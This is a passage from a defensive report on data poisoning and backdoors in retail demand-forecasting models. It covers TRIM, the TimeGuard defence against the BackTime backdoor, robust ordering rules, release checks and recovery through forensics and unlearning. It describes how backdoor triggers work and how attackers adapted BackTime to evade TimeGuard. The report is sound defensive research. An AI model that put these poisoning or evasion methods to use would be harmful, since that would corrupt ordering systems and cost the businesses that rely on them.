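With 20 false records for every 100 genuine ones, the factor is 1.25. The guarantee holds however the attacker chose the false records, but only if TRIM finds the best solution, and it can stop at a worse one. The guarantee also doesn't cover the remaining genuine records, which could be the busiest weeks of the year.

#### Why TRIM may discard demand peaks

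Now suppose the false week in the example shows sales of 130 bags instead of 100, and the history also contains a genuine holiday week with a 30-cent discount and sales of 190. The model has no column for holidays. TRIM is still set to remove one record as false, and it removes the holiday week whichever six of the seven weeks it starts with. It keeps the false record and estimates that each 10 cents of discount adds 5.7 bags. It forecasts 144 bags for a normal week with a 60-cent discount, which is 16 too few.

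The guarantee holds here, because it covers five of the six genuine weeks and the holiday is the sixth.

A separate column for holidays would help, because a linear model can fit a row exactly if no other row has a value in that column. This could also protect the one-record backdoor from the third section. If TRIM's random starting set included the false row, as it usually would, the row's error would be zero and TRIM would keep it. Jagielski and colleagues evaluated only untargeted poisoning, so their results don't show how well TRIM stops backdoors or targeted attacks.

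A company also doesn't know how many of its records are false. If it guesses too low, TRIM keeps some of the false ones. If it guesses 4% and none are false, TRIM discards the 4% of genuine records that fit worst. At the depot, this would reduce the standard deviation of the remaining errors from 200 bags to about 178, so a reserve of 1.645 standard deviations would fall from 329 bags to 293. A sensible approach would be to run TRIM with several guesses, look at which records it drops each time, and calculate the reserve from all the records that pass a check.

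### Thirteen defences adapted to forecasting

Until recently, almost all research on backdoor defences dealt with classifiers. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapts thirteen of these defences to neural forecasting models and introduces a new one, TimeGuard. It tests the defences against several attacks on three neural models, using traffic counts, weather records and electrical transformer temperatures.

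The main attack was BackTime, the backdoor described in the third section, with its original settings. The table shows the results on the traffic data, averaged over the three models. A better defense produces a higher error against the attacker's target and a lower error on normal data.

| Defence | How it works | Needs trusted data? | Error against target | Error on normal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
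| None | – | – | 14.2 | 17.6 |
| Spectral, TED, TED++ | Remove suspicious examples before training | TED and TED++ do | 14.0 to 15.2 | 18.6 to 18.7 |
| IMS | Tries to reconstruct the trigger | Yes | 14.4 | 18.4 |
| ABL, ESTI | Use training errors to separate out suspicious examples | ESTI does | 14.5 to 15.9 | 18.8 to 19.2 |
| Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD | Repair the model after training | Yes | 18.2 to 19.7 | 18.6 to 18.9 |
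| PDB | Plants a defensive backdoor during training | Yes | 22.4 | 19.0 |
| TimeGuard | Trains on the more reliable parts of each series | No | 39.3 | 18.0 |

The other three defences, STRIP, TeCo and IBD-PSC, inspect the recent data each time the model makes a forecast. The best of them, TeCo, had an average AUC of 0.55, hardly better than guessing. All three also took 4 to 100 times as long as a normal forecast. A company that orders once a night could perhaps accept the delay, but not such poor detection.

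#### Why filtering and training loss fail

A training example for these models is a window of 12 time steps of history and the following 12 steps, covering every series. BackTime alters only 30% of the series. A filter that gives the whole window one score mostly measures the other 70%, which dilutes the signs of poisoning. If a retailer used such a filter on 20,000 items, removing one suspicious window would also discard the data for thousands of untouched items.

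ABL and ESTI rely on training loss, the model's error on each training example. Training loss can separate poisoned from clean examples in classifiers, but in a forecasting model both kinds of example soon had similar losses. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that one reason is the overlap between windows. A trigger and its pattern together cover 11 steps, so at least part of them appears in 34 different 24-step windows. The trigger ends exactly where the history ends in only one of these windows. The rest contain fragments that are hard to predict, which makes poisoned and clean examples harder to tell apart.

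Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and PDB, the four defences that partly worked, all use verified clean data. The model can learn normal behaviour from these data without the defender having to guess which training windows are poisoned. A retailer would have to take them from the trusted subset described in the fifth section.

#### How TimeGuard works

TimeGuard evaluates each series separately. If a window contains false coffee sales, it can exclude the coffee data from that window and still train on the tea data. It starts with a small pool of windows for each series and then enlarges the pool.

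TimeGuard uses two tests to choose the starting pool. It first trains a second model to estimate the past from the future. A backdoor teaches a model that the pattern follows the trigger, but it doesn't create an equally consistent link in reverse. TimeGuard therefore selects the 20% of windows where the second model's error is lowest.

The other test detects windows that are unusually similar to each other. Nguyen and colleagues prove, for a simplified forecasting model, that the upper limit on a backdoor's error falls as the poisoned examples become more alike. TimeGuard calculates how closely each window correlates with its nearest neighbours, with most weight on the time steps where the history meets the future, then selects the 20% of windows that least resemble their neighbours. Windows that pass both tests form the starting pool.

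After ten passes through this pool, TimeGuard gradually expands it to half of all windows. At each update, it finds the windows least similar to those outside the pool and admits the ones among them with the lowest training loss. It uses similarity as well as loss because selecting for low loss alone would let poisoned windows back in.

Nguyen and colleagues removed parts of TimeGuard to see which mattered. When it judged whole windows instead of separate series, the error against the target fell from 39.3 to 14.9, almost the same as with no defence. Using training loss alone to expand the pool reduced the error to 22.9. Removing both starting tests reduced it only to 38.6 under BackTime, although the researchers call these tests critical.

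#### Limits of TimeGuard

TimeGuard's advantage varied between datasets. On the weather data, it raised the error against the target from 15.9 to 66.5, compared with 56.4 for PDB, and left normal accuracy about the same. On the transformer temperatures, it barely outperformed PDB (1.44 against 1.42), and its error on normal data was 14% higher than without a defence.

A forecast can also have a high error against the attacker's target and still be wrong. With a simple random trigger, TimeGuard raised this error on the traffic data to 104.7, almost six times the normal forecast error. The forecasts didn't follow the planted pattern, but they could still have been far from the real traffic. An ordering system using such forecasts might avoid the order the attacker wanted but place a different bad one.

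The defence also weakened when the attacker knew how it worked. Nguyen and colleagues modified BackTime to pass the backward test and make the poisoned windows less alike. The defended model's error against the attacker's target then fell from 39.3 to 30.6, still about twice the undefended model's 15.3. Making the windows less alike seems to have slightly weakened the attack itself.

TimeGuard might also mistake regular half-price promotions for poisoning, because they produce similar jumps in demand. A rare holiday peak would pass the similarity test, but its training loss might be too high for it to enter the pool. Two years of weekly sales contain only 81 windows of 24 weeks, and TimeGuard would use about 40 of them for each item. Nguyen and colleagues report that TimeGuard was also the best defence on count data and on data whose distribution changes. This is encouraging because sales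 have both features, but a retailer would still need to check its accuracy during promotions and holidays.

TimeGuard is also designed for backdoors. Correlation depends on the shape of a series, not its level, so adding 60 false sales every week would leave the correlations between windows unchanged. The company also has to control the training itself, because it can't be sure that an outside firm used the defence.

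### Ordering rules that allow for uncertain demand

Even if the forecast is wrong, the ordering rule might limit the damage. Distributionally robust ordering considers a range of possible demand distributions and chooses the order with the lowest expected cost under the worst of them.

Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, describe the earliest version, which Herbert Scarf published in 1958. Scarf assumed that the company knows only the mean and standard deviation of demand. Except at low critical ratios, his rule is:

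order = mean + (standard deviation / 2) × (2r − 1) / √(r(1 − r))

At the depot, where the critical ratio r is 0.95, Scarf's order is 1,413 bags, compared with 1,329 under the normal distribution. If demand really follows a normal distribution, the larger order raises the expected weekly cost of unsold bags and missed sales from about $41 to $44. This extra cost grows quickly at higher ratios. With r = 0.99, Scarf's order is 1,985 bags, while the normal distribution gives 1,465.

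The rule can set the order to zero when the ratio is low. For sandwiches with average sales of 50 and a standard deviation of 30, this happens whenever r is below about 0.26.

Scarf's robust rule protects against not knowing the shape of the demand distribution, but it takes the mean and standard deviation as given, and false records can change both. In the second section's example, a single false week of 3,000 bags would inflate Scarf's order the most, to about 1,593 bags, compared with 1,477 for the rule based on the average and spread and 1,348 for the quantile rule.

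#### Tests with contaminated demand

Das and colleagues tested whether robust orders help when demand is more extreme than expected. They mixed each of three standard demand distributions with a heavy-tailed one, in which very high demand is more common. When r was close to 1, a little contamination was enough to make the robust order cheaper than the standard one. Without contamination, the robust order can't be cheaper, because the standard order is the best one for that distribution.

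This test contaminated customers' actual demand, not the records used to choose the order. It also used a contaminating distribution for which the robust order is optimal. It therefore provides evidence about unexpected surges in demand, but little about poisoning.

Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2023), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, came closer by contaminating the records. Their method estimates a range of plausible demand models from the data, finds the worst distribution close to each, and chooses the order with the lowest average of these worst-case costs. Searching farther from each model makes the method more cautious.

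In the simulation, demand was between 1 and 15 units. 80% of the records came from the true distribution and 20% from a random one, which changed in each of 200 runs. The table shows results with 50 records. The lowest possible average cost was 47.21.

| Ordering method | Average cost, clean records | Average cost, 20% contaminated | Variance of cost, 20% contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best order for the recorded demand | 48.21 | 48.26 | 685 |
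| Robust order, least cautious of three calibrated settings | 48.22 | 48.63 | 322 |
| Robust order, most cautious of the three | 50.44 | 49.97 | 153 |

Shapiro and colleagues say their method outperforms the alternatives on contaminated data. It made costs much less variable, but with 50 records it didn't lower the average cost. With only five contaminated records, the least cautious setting cost 48.68 on average, compared with 50.04 for the ordinary order. The method therefore seems most useful for new products with very little history. A retailer that orders thousands of items every week would probably care more about the average, since good and bad weeks for different items partly cancel out.

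#### Random contamination and attackers

In this test, having 20% false records raised the average cost of the ordinary order by only 0.05, because the random errors raised some orders and lowered others. An attacker would make all the false records push the order in the same direction. As the second section explained, 5% false records would be enough to raise the depot's quantile order to any figure. A supplier who cites a test with 20% random contamination has therefore not shown that its ordering software can withstand 20% poisoning.

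Some robust methods may give false records more influence. For comparison, Shapiro and colleagues used one that varies only the weights of the demand figures already in the table. It can't remove a false peak, and if high demand is the most expensive outcome, it plans as if that peak were more common than the table suggests.

Another method, based on the Wasserstein distance, covers every distribution that results from moving the recorded figures by up to a set average distance. Shapiro and colleagues note that the simplest version gives the same newsvendor order as the recorded data, whatever the limit, so a company could buy this "robust" feature and see no change in its orders.

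The table compares what the defences in this section require and what they cost.

| Method | What it assumes | What researchers tested it on | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier filters | False records lie far from genuine ones | Spam and film reviews; attacks with 3% poisoned data got through | Can delete genuine peaks |
| TRIM | A linear model, mostly genuine records, and a known number of false ones | Health care, loans and house prices with 4% to 20% false records | Drops the specified number of records even if all are genuine |
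| Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and PDB | A trusted subset | Backdoors in traffic, weather and transformer data | Checking the subset; 6% to 8% more error on normal traffic data under BackTime |
| TimeGuard | Poisoned windows resemble one another, and the company controls training | The same backdoors and data | 58% more training time on traffic data; up to 14% more error on normal data under BackTime |
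| Scarf's robust order | The recorded mean and standard deviation are correct | Simulated demand with extra extreme values, not false records | 84 more bags and about $3 a week at the invented depot |
| Bayesian robust order | A suitable family of demand models and level of caution | Simulated demand with 20% random false records | Average cost up to about 5% higher with 50 clean records |

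## Checking a retrained model before it orders, and recovering after poisoning

Filters and robust training let some false records through, so a company should check what each retrained model would order before letting it place orders. Average forecast error is a poor check. If a retailer has 10,000 items with an average error of 20%, and poisoning raises one item's error from 20% to 100%, the average rises by only 0.008 percentage points.

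Even that small rise may not appear if the test records come from the same ERP system as the training records, because false sales in the test make a poisoned forecast look correct. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem at Meta, which retrains some models every few hours or days and tests each on held-back records. Those records probably contain the same errors as the training data, so a bad model can pass.

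### Automated checks on the data

Meta's engineers therefore wanted to check each day's data before a model trained on it. They first set alarms for any column in which the share of filled-in values fell by more than 30%. So many of the alarms were false that the engineers silenced them and eventually abandoned the method. *Auto-Validate* (Song, 2021) reports a similar problem with existing checks on text data, which in an ordering system would include product codes and supplier names.

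Shankar and colleagues replaced Meta's alarms with a method called GATE. It groups related columns and calculates six statistics for each column, such as the mean and the number of distinct values. It then compares each day with the most similar earlier days, which accounts for weekends and holidays. In a case study on Instagram's data, GATE's precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) averaged 2.1 times that of an earlier method.

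However, GATE is designed to detect engineering faults, which typically break a whole column. Shankar and colleagues count a day's data as corrupted only if a model retrained on it becomes less accurate. They would therefore count an alarm about targeted poisoning as false if the poisoning left average accuracy unchanged, so a company still needs to check the orders themselves.

If new models are blocked too often, an outdated one stays in use, but some delay is probably acceptable for an ordering system. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) cites a finding by Zanotti that retraining less often did not harm the accuracy of global models, which learn from many series at once. This may hold only while demand patterns are fairly stable, so a long delay just before the holiday season would be riskier.

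### Release checks

The evidence on most of the following checks is thin, so the figures are calculations for invented items, not results from real ordering systems.

#### Score the model on the trusted subset

The company should start by testing the retrained model on the trusted subset. It must keep these records out of the training data, or the score will look too good. Some companies may hold back the last four weeks of data for a test and then retrain on everything before release, which means they never test the model they release.

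This check should catch untargeted poisoning. It can also catch targeted poisoning if the target is in the subset and the company looks at each item's error separately. But a random subset of 300 items out of 20,000 has only a 1.5% chance of including any particular item. Most of the work is in verifying the records, which staff have to keep doing as older records become less relevant.

#### Compare its orders with the previous model's

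Next, the company gives the old and new models the same sales and stock data, applies the same ordering rules, and compares the orders for every item. If false sales have entered the training data since the last release, the coffee order may rise from fifteen cases to twenty while most other orders barely change.

Some differences between the old and new models' orders are harmless, because they come from chance in training or from rounding to full cases. Training the new model twice shows how much its orders vary by chance. If the two versions rarely differ by more than a case, a five-case difference between the old and new models needs an explanation.

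Computing both sets of orders is cheap, but investigating the differences takes time. The comparison also has three blind spots:

- If the false records were already there when the old model was trained, both models may order too much.
- False figures in the recent sales data affect both models, so the comparison can miss input manipulation.
- Like a rolling baseline, the comparison can miss gradual poisoning. An order that rises by 2% at every monthly release ends the year 27% higher. Comparing the new model with one approved a year earlier would help.

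One week's orders won't show how the new model behaves during a promotion, so the company should also run both models on past weeks. This might expose a backdoor, because the backdoors described in the third section put the trigger in the training history, and the two models' forecasts could diverge where it appears. This is an inference from how the attacks work, but an attacker who controls the training platform could remove the trigger from the history after training.

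#### Rank the differences by money

A team can't investigate thousands of differences, so it should start with the most expensive. For a larger order, the money at stake is the cost of the extra goods. At $3.10 a bag, five extra cases of coffee cost $186. For a smaller order, the money at stake is mainly the profit on sales the shop might miss.

The company should also add up the differences for each supplier. If coffee orders rose by five cases at each of 400 branches, the increase would cost $74,400 in total but only $186 per branch, so a team that checked only the 100 largest differences would probably see none of these.

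Ranking by money can overlook cheap items that matter a lot. A missing 20-cent part can stop a production line, so a manufacturer should rank such parts by the cost of running out.

#### Run it alongside the old model

The new model can then make daily forecasts while the old one keeps placing orders. This can reveal faults that appear only with live data, such as a missing promotions file, and the company can compare the forecasts with actual sales.

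A short trial gives little evidence about a single item. Suppose the poisoned model forecasts 300 bags a week, true sales average 240, and weekly sales have a standard deviation of 48. After four weeks, the average forecast would be about 2.5 standard errors too high. Among 20,000 unpoisoned items, chance alone would produce roughly 124 gaps that large. A trial is therefore better for examining items that the order comparison has already flagged than for finding new ones.

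The trial also favours low forecasts, because recorded sales understate demand when an item sells out. If the old model orders too little, a correct higher forecast from the new one will look wrong. A backdoor will stay hidden unless its trigger happens to appear during the trial.

#### Cap the size and change of orders

A cap limits the damage even if every earlier check has failed. It applies to the final order, so it also catches errors caused by a false lead time or stock record. The software should hold any order above the cap until someone reviews it, because silently reducing the order could leave a shop short of goods before a holiday.

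The difficulty is choosing the limit. In the second section, an item with average weekly sales of 1,000 units had orders with a standard deviation of at least 255. If its orders follow a normal distribution and a retailer has 20,000 similar items, the choice looks like this:

| Orders held if they exceed the average by | False coffee order (33% too high) | Honest orders held each week |
|---|---|---|
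| 25% | Held | About 3,300 |
| 50% | Not held | About 500 |

A cap measured against the previous order can be useless against a patient attacker. If each order can be 25% larger than the last, the fourth can be 2.4 times the starting quantity. Measuring against a verified baseline, with a separate allowance for approved promotions, is safer. The company also needs a cap on each supplier's total, so that small increases can't add up unnoticed, and a minimum order level for items that must not run out. An insider who can edit these limits can get around them, so the person who enters stock corrections shouldn't be able to change the limits.

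#### Send exceptions to a person

Planners in many companies already review and adjust computer forecasts, so there is some evidence about how well they do it. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), a review of earlier research, describes a series of studies at a British healthcare company in which managers were good at picking out inaccurate forecasts to revise, and large adjustments improved accuracy more often than small ones. Their changes helped overall but made the forecasts too optimistic. The review also covers a study comparing warehouse planners with students and a statistical method, in which only product knowledge made forecasts significantly more accurate.

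*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, cites evidence from four large supply-chain companies that downward adjustments improved accuracy more than upward ones. This suggests that planners may be too willing to accept orders that are too large, which is what a supplier poisoning the forecast would want. These studies did not involve poisoning, and a planner who can spot a bad forecast may still miss a false one that looks plausible.

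The reviewer should therefore know the product and see the old order, the new order, recent payments and the last stock count. Asking reviewers for their own estimate before showing them the model's figure might make them less likely to just agree with it.

*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) notes that earlier research on manual changes found bias, overreaction and undocumented interventions. Each change needs a record of who made it and why. Otherwise, an insider could use the review to change an order directly, and an investigator couldn't tell this from an honest mistake.

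### Testing the checks with planted records

A company can test its checks by planting harmless false records in a copy of its data. The copy must have no connection to suppliers or to the real training table. Someone who doesn't run the checks chooses the records and keeps a sealed list of them. The usual staff then retrain the model on the copy and run the normal checks without knowing which items to look at.

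If the checks catch all 20 planted records, the company can be 95% confident only that the catch rate is at least about 86%, because checks with an 86% catch rate would still catch all 20 about one time in 20. Showing a catch rate of at least 95% with the same confidence requires 59 catches out of 59, or 92 out of 93 if the checks miss one record.

These figures apply only to the kind of record planted. Catching 59 sales with an extra zero does not show that the check would catch a small, steady increase in coffee sales. The trials also have to be independent. If 59 false sales go into one file and a single alarm flags the file, that counts as one success. The company should also count false alarms, because a check that flags every item will catch every planted record.

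It helps to note which check caught each planted record and how long that took. If only the final reviewer catches any, the automated checks are adding little. The exercise can also include a practice recovery, so that staff find out before they need the old model whether it still runs.

### Recovering after poisoning

#### Stop automatic orders

Once someone confirms that records are false, the company should stop automatic orders for the affected items, including those created by overnight rules that turn planned orders into purchase orders. It should also cancel unneeded orders that haven't shipped. The list of affected items should be broad at first. For example, if one account entered false coffee sales, the list should include every other item whose records that account changed.

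Stopping all orders could empty the shelves and do more harm than the attack. Planners can instead order the suspect items manually for a while, basing quantities on sales that match payment records.

#### Return to the last verified data and model

Before replacing anything, the company should save the suspect model, its training data and the inputs that produced the strange forecasts, because investigators will need them.

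The most recent backup may also be poisoned. If false sales began in early March and someone notices in June, the false sales could have affected the models trained on 1 April, 1 May and 1 June, so the company has to go back to the model from 1 March. It should therefore keep approved versions and their hashes for at least two years, which is how long false rows can stay in the training table.

The old model can still forecast wrongly after it is restored if its recent input includes false sales figures. The company also has to correct those figures, or have planners set the orders until they are corrected.

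#### Find the false records and the orders they influenced

Lineage can lead investigators from one false record to others from the same source. If they have only a strange result from the model, they need a way to work backwards. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, introduced a method that starts from a single misclassified example:

1. Divide the training data into two groups according to how each example affects the model.
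2. Adjust the model so that it approximately forgets one group.
3. If the model is still at least as confident in the wrong answer, treat that group as innocent and set it aside.
4. Divide the remaining data again, and repeat until no more can be set aside.

On image and malware classifiers, the method found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples, and at least 98.4% of the examples it identified were poisoned. Each search took between two minutes and three and a half hours. Attackers who knew the method and tried to evade it reduced these percentages by less than 4 points in most tests.

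Shan and colleagues did not test forecasting models, and using their method on one would require a different measure of confidence, such as how close the forecast stays to the suspicious one. The method also has to start from a known error. A mistaken label is easy to recognise, but a coffee forecast of 300 bags might be an ordinary forecasting error rather than a result of poisoning.

They also warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone crafts an error that makes the method blame an innocent data provider. A supplier could try this against a competitor. They conclude that nobody should assign blame without reliable records of where the data came from and human confirmation.

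Later work traces poisoning to contributors instead of individual records. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2025), Jia, Fang and colleagues present what they call the first method for doing this in federated learning, where several parties train one model without pooling their data. This is the closest analogue to finding a trading partner that supplied false demand figures, although an ordinary ordering system pools its data and can search the records directly.

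Once investigators have found the false records, they should list every order that used them as recent input or came from a model trained on them. Recalculating those orders with corrected data shows how much the false records changed each one and which supplier gained.

#### Correct the stock records

A clean model will still order the wrong amount if the stock record is wrong. A false sale in the ERP system also lowers recorded stock, and deleting the sale from the training table doesn't correct the stock record. Staff need to count the affected items, because reversing the false entries would miss any theft or genuine errors that have happened since.

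If the false records made orders too small, the company should mark the resulting sold-out weeks before retraining, so that the model doesn't treat sales limited by stock as low demand and keep forecasting too low.

#### Retrain, or try to unlearn the false records

The company can now retrain on the corrected data. Some researchers hope to avoid this step with machine unlearning, which edits a trained model to remove the influence of chosen records.

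*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a small language model. Each method had access to every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training, but none worked as well as retraining the model without the poison.

The simplest method, further training on the clean data, worked fairly well against untargeted poisoning. With 2.5% of the images poisoned, it raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%. But it typically failed against targeted poisoning, even when overall accuracy stayed good.

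Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures, which they support with experiments on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model further than ordinary ones do, and in a direction that training on clean examples hardly corrects.

Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, report that they nearly eliminated backdoors without the original training data, using a small set of examples with the same kind of corruption. This could help a company that bought its model, if it can work out what the trigger looks like. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) estimates that removing about 1,000 poisoned examples from a text summariser takes 30 to 40 minutes. Its method restores an earlier version of the model if the score on clean data falls below 95% of the original, which protects general quality but doesn't show whether the poison has gone. *MUBox* (2025) found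 that results varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even when the defender had identified the poisoned data.

The defender will usually have found only some of the false records, and the rest will poison the retrained model too. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of the training data. Retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples did not remove the harm, but an unlearning method called SSD removed a simple backdoor when given only 10% of them. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed a version of SSD that reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Unlearning may therefore be most useful when the search for false records is incomplete, though none of these tests used forecasting models.

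Deletion is harder in forecasting because training windows overlap. In *On Unlearning for Time-series Forecasting*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) remove every window that contains a deleted observation, whether as input or as a value to predict. If each window has eight weeks of history and a two-week forecast, one false week can affect ten windows. Two years of weekly sales contain only 95 such windows per item, so deleting ten would remove over a tenth of them. When payment records show the true figure, correcting the week is better than deleting it.

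*Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (Ye, 2026) compared unlearning with full retraining on models that forecast how much share prices would fluctuate. Only one of twelve combinations of model and unlearning method stayed close to the retrained model in every test period. Full retraining took 3 to 18 minutes on one graphics processor. The deleted data were genuine, so the study didn't test poisoning, but its results suggest that a company with a model of similar size has little reason to avoid retraining.

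Ye also shows that deleted dates can still affect derived data, such as rolling averages, and model settings chosen before the deletion. After correcting the sales history, a retailer should therefore recalculate its seasonal patterns and reserves, and choose the model's settings again if it originally chose them using poisoned data.

The retrained model then has to pass the same release checks as any other, with the restored model as the baseline. The company can resume automatic ordering a few items at a time, starting with those that are cheap to overstock and easy to count.
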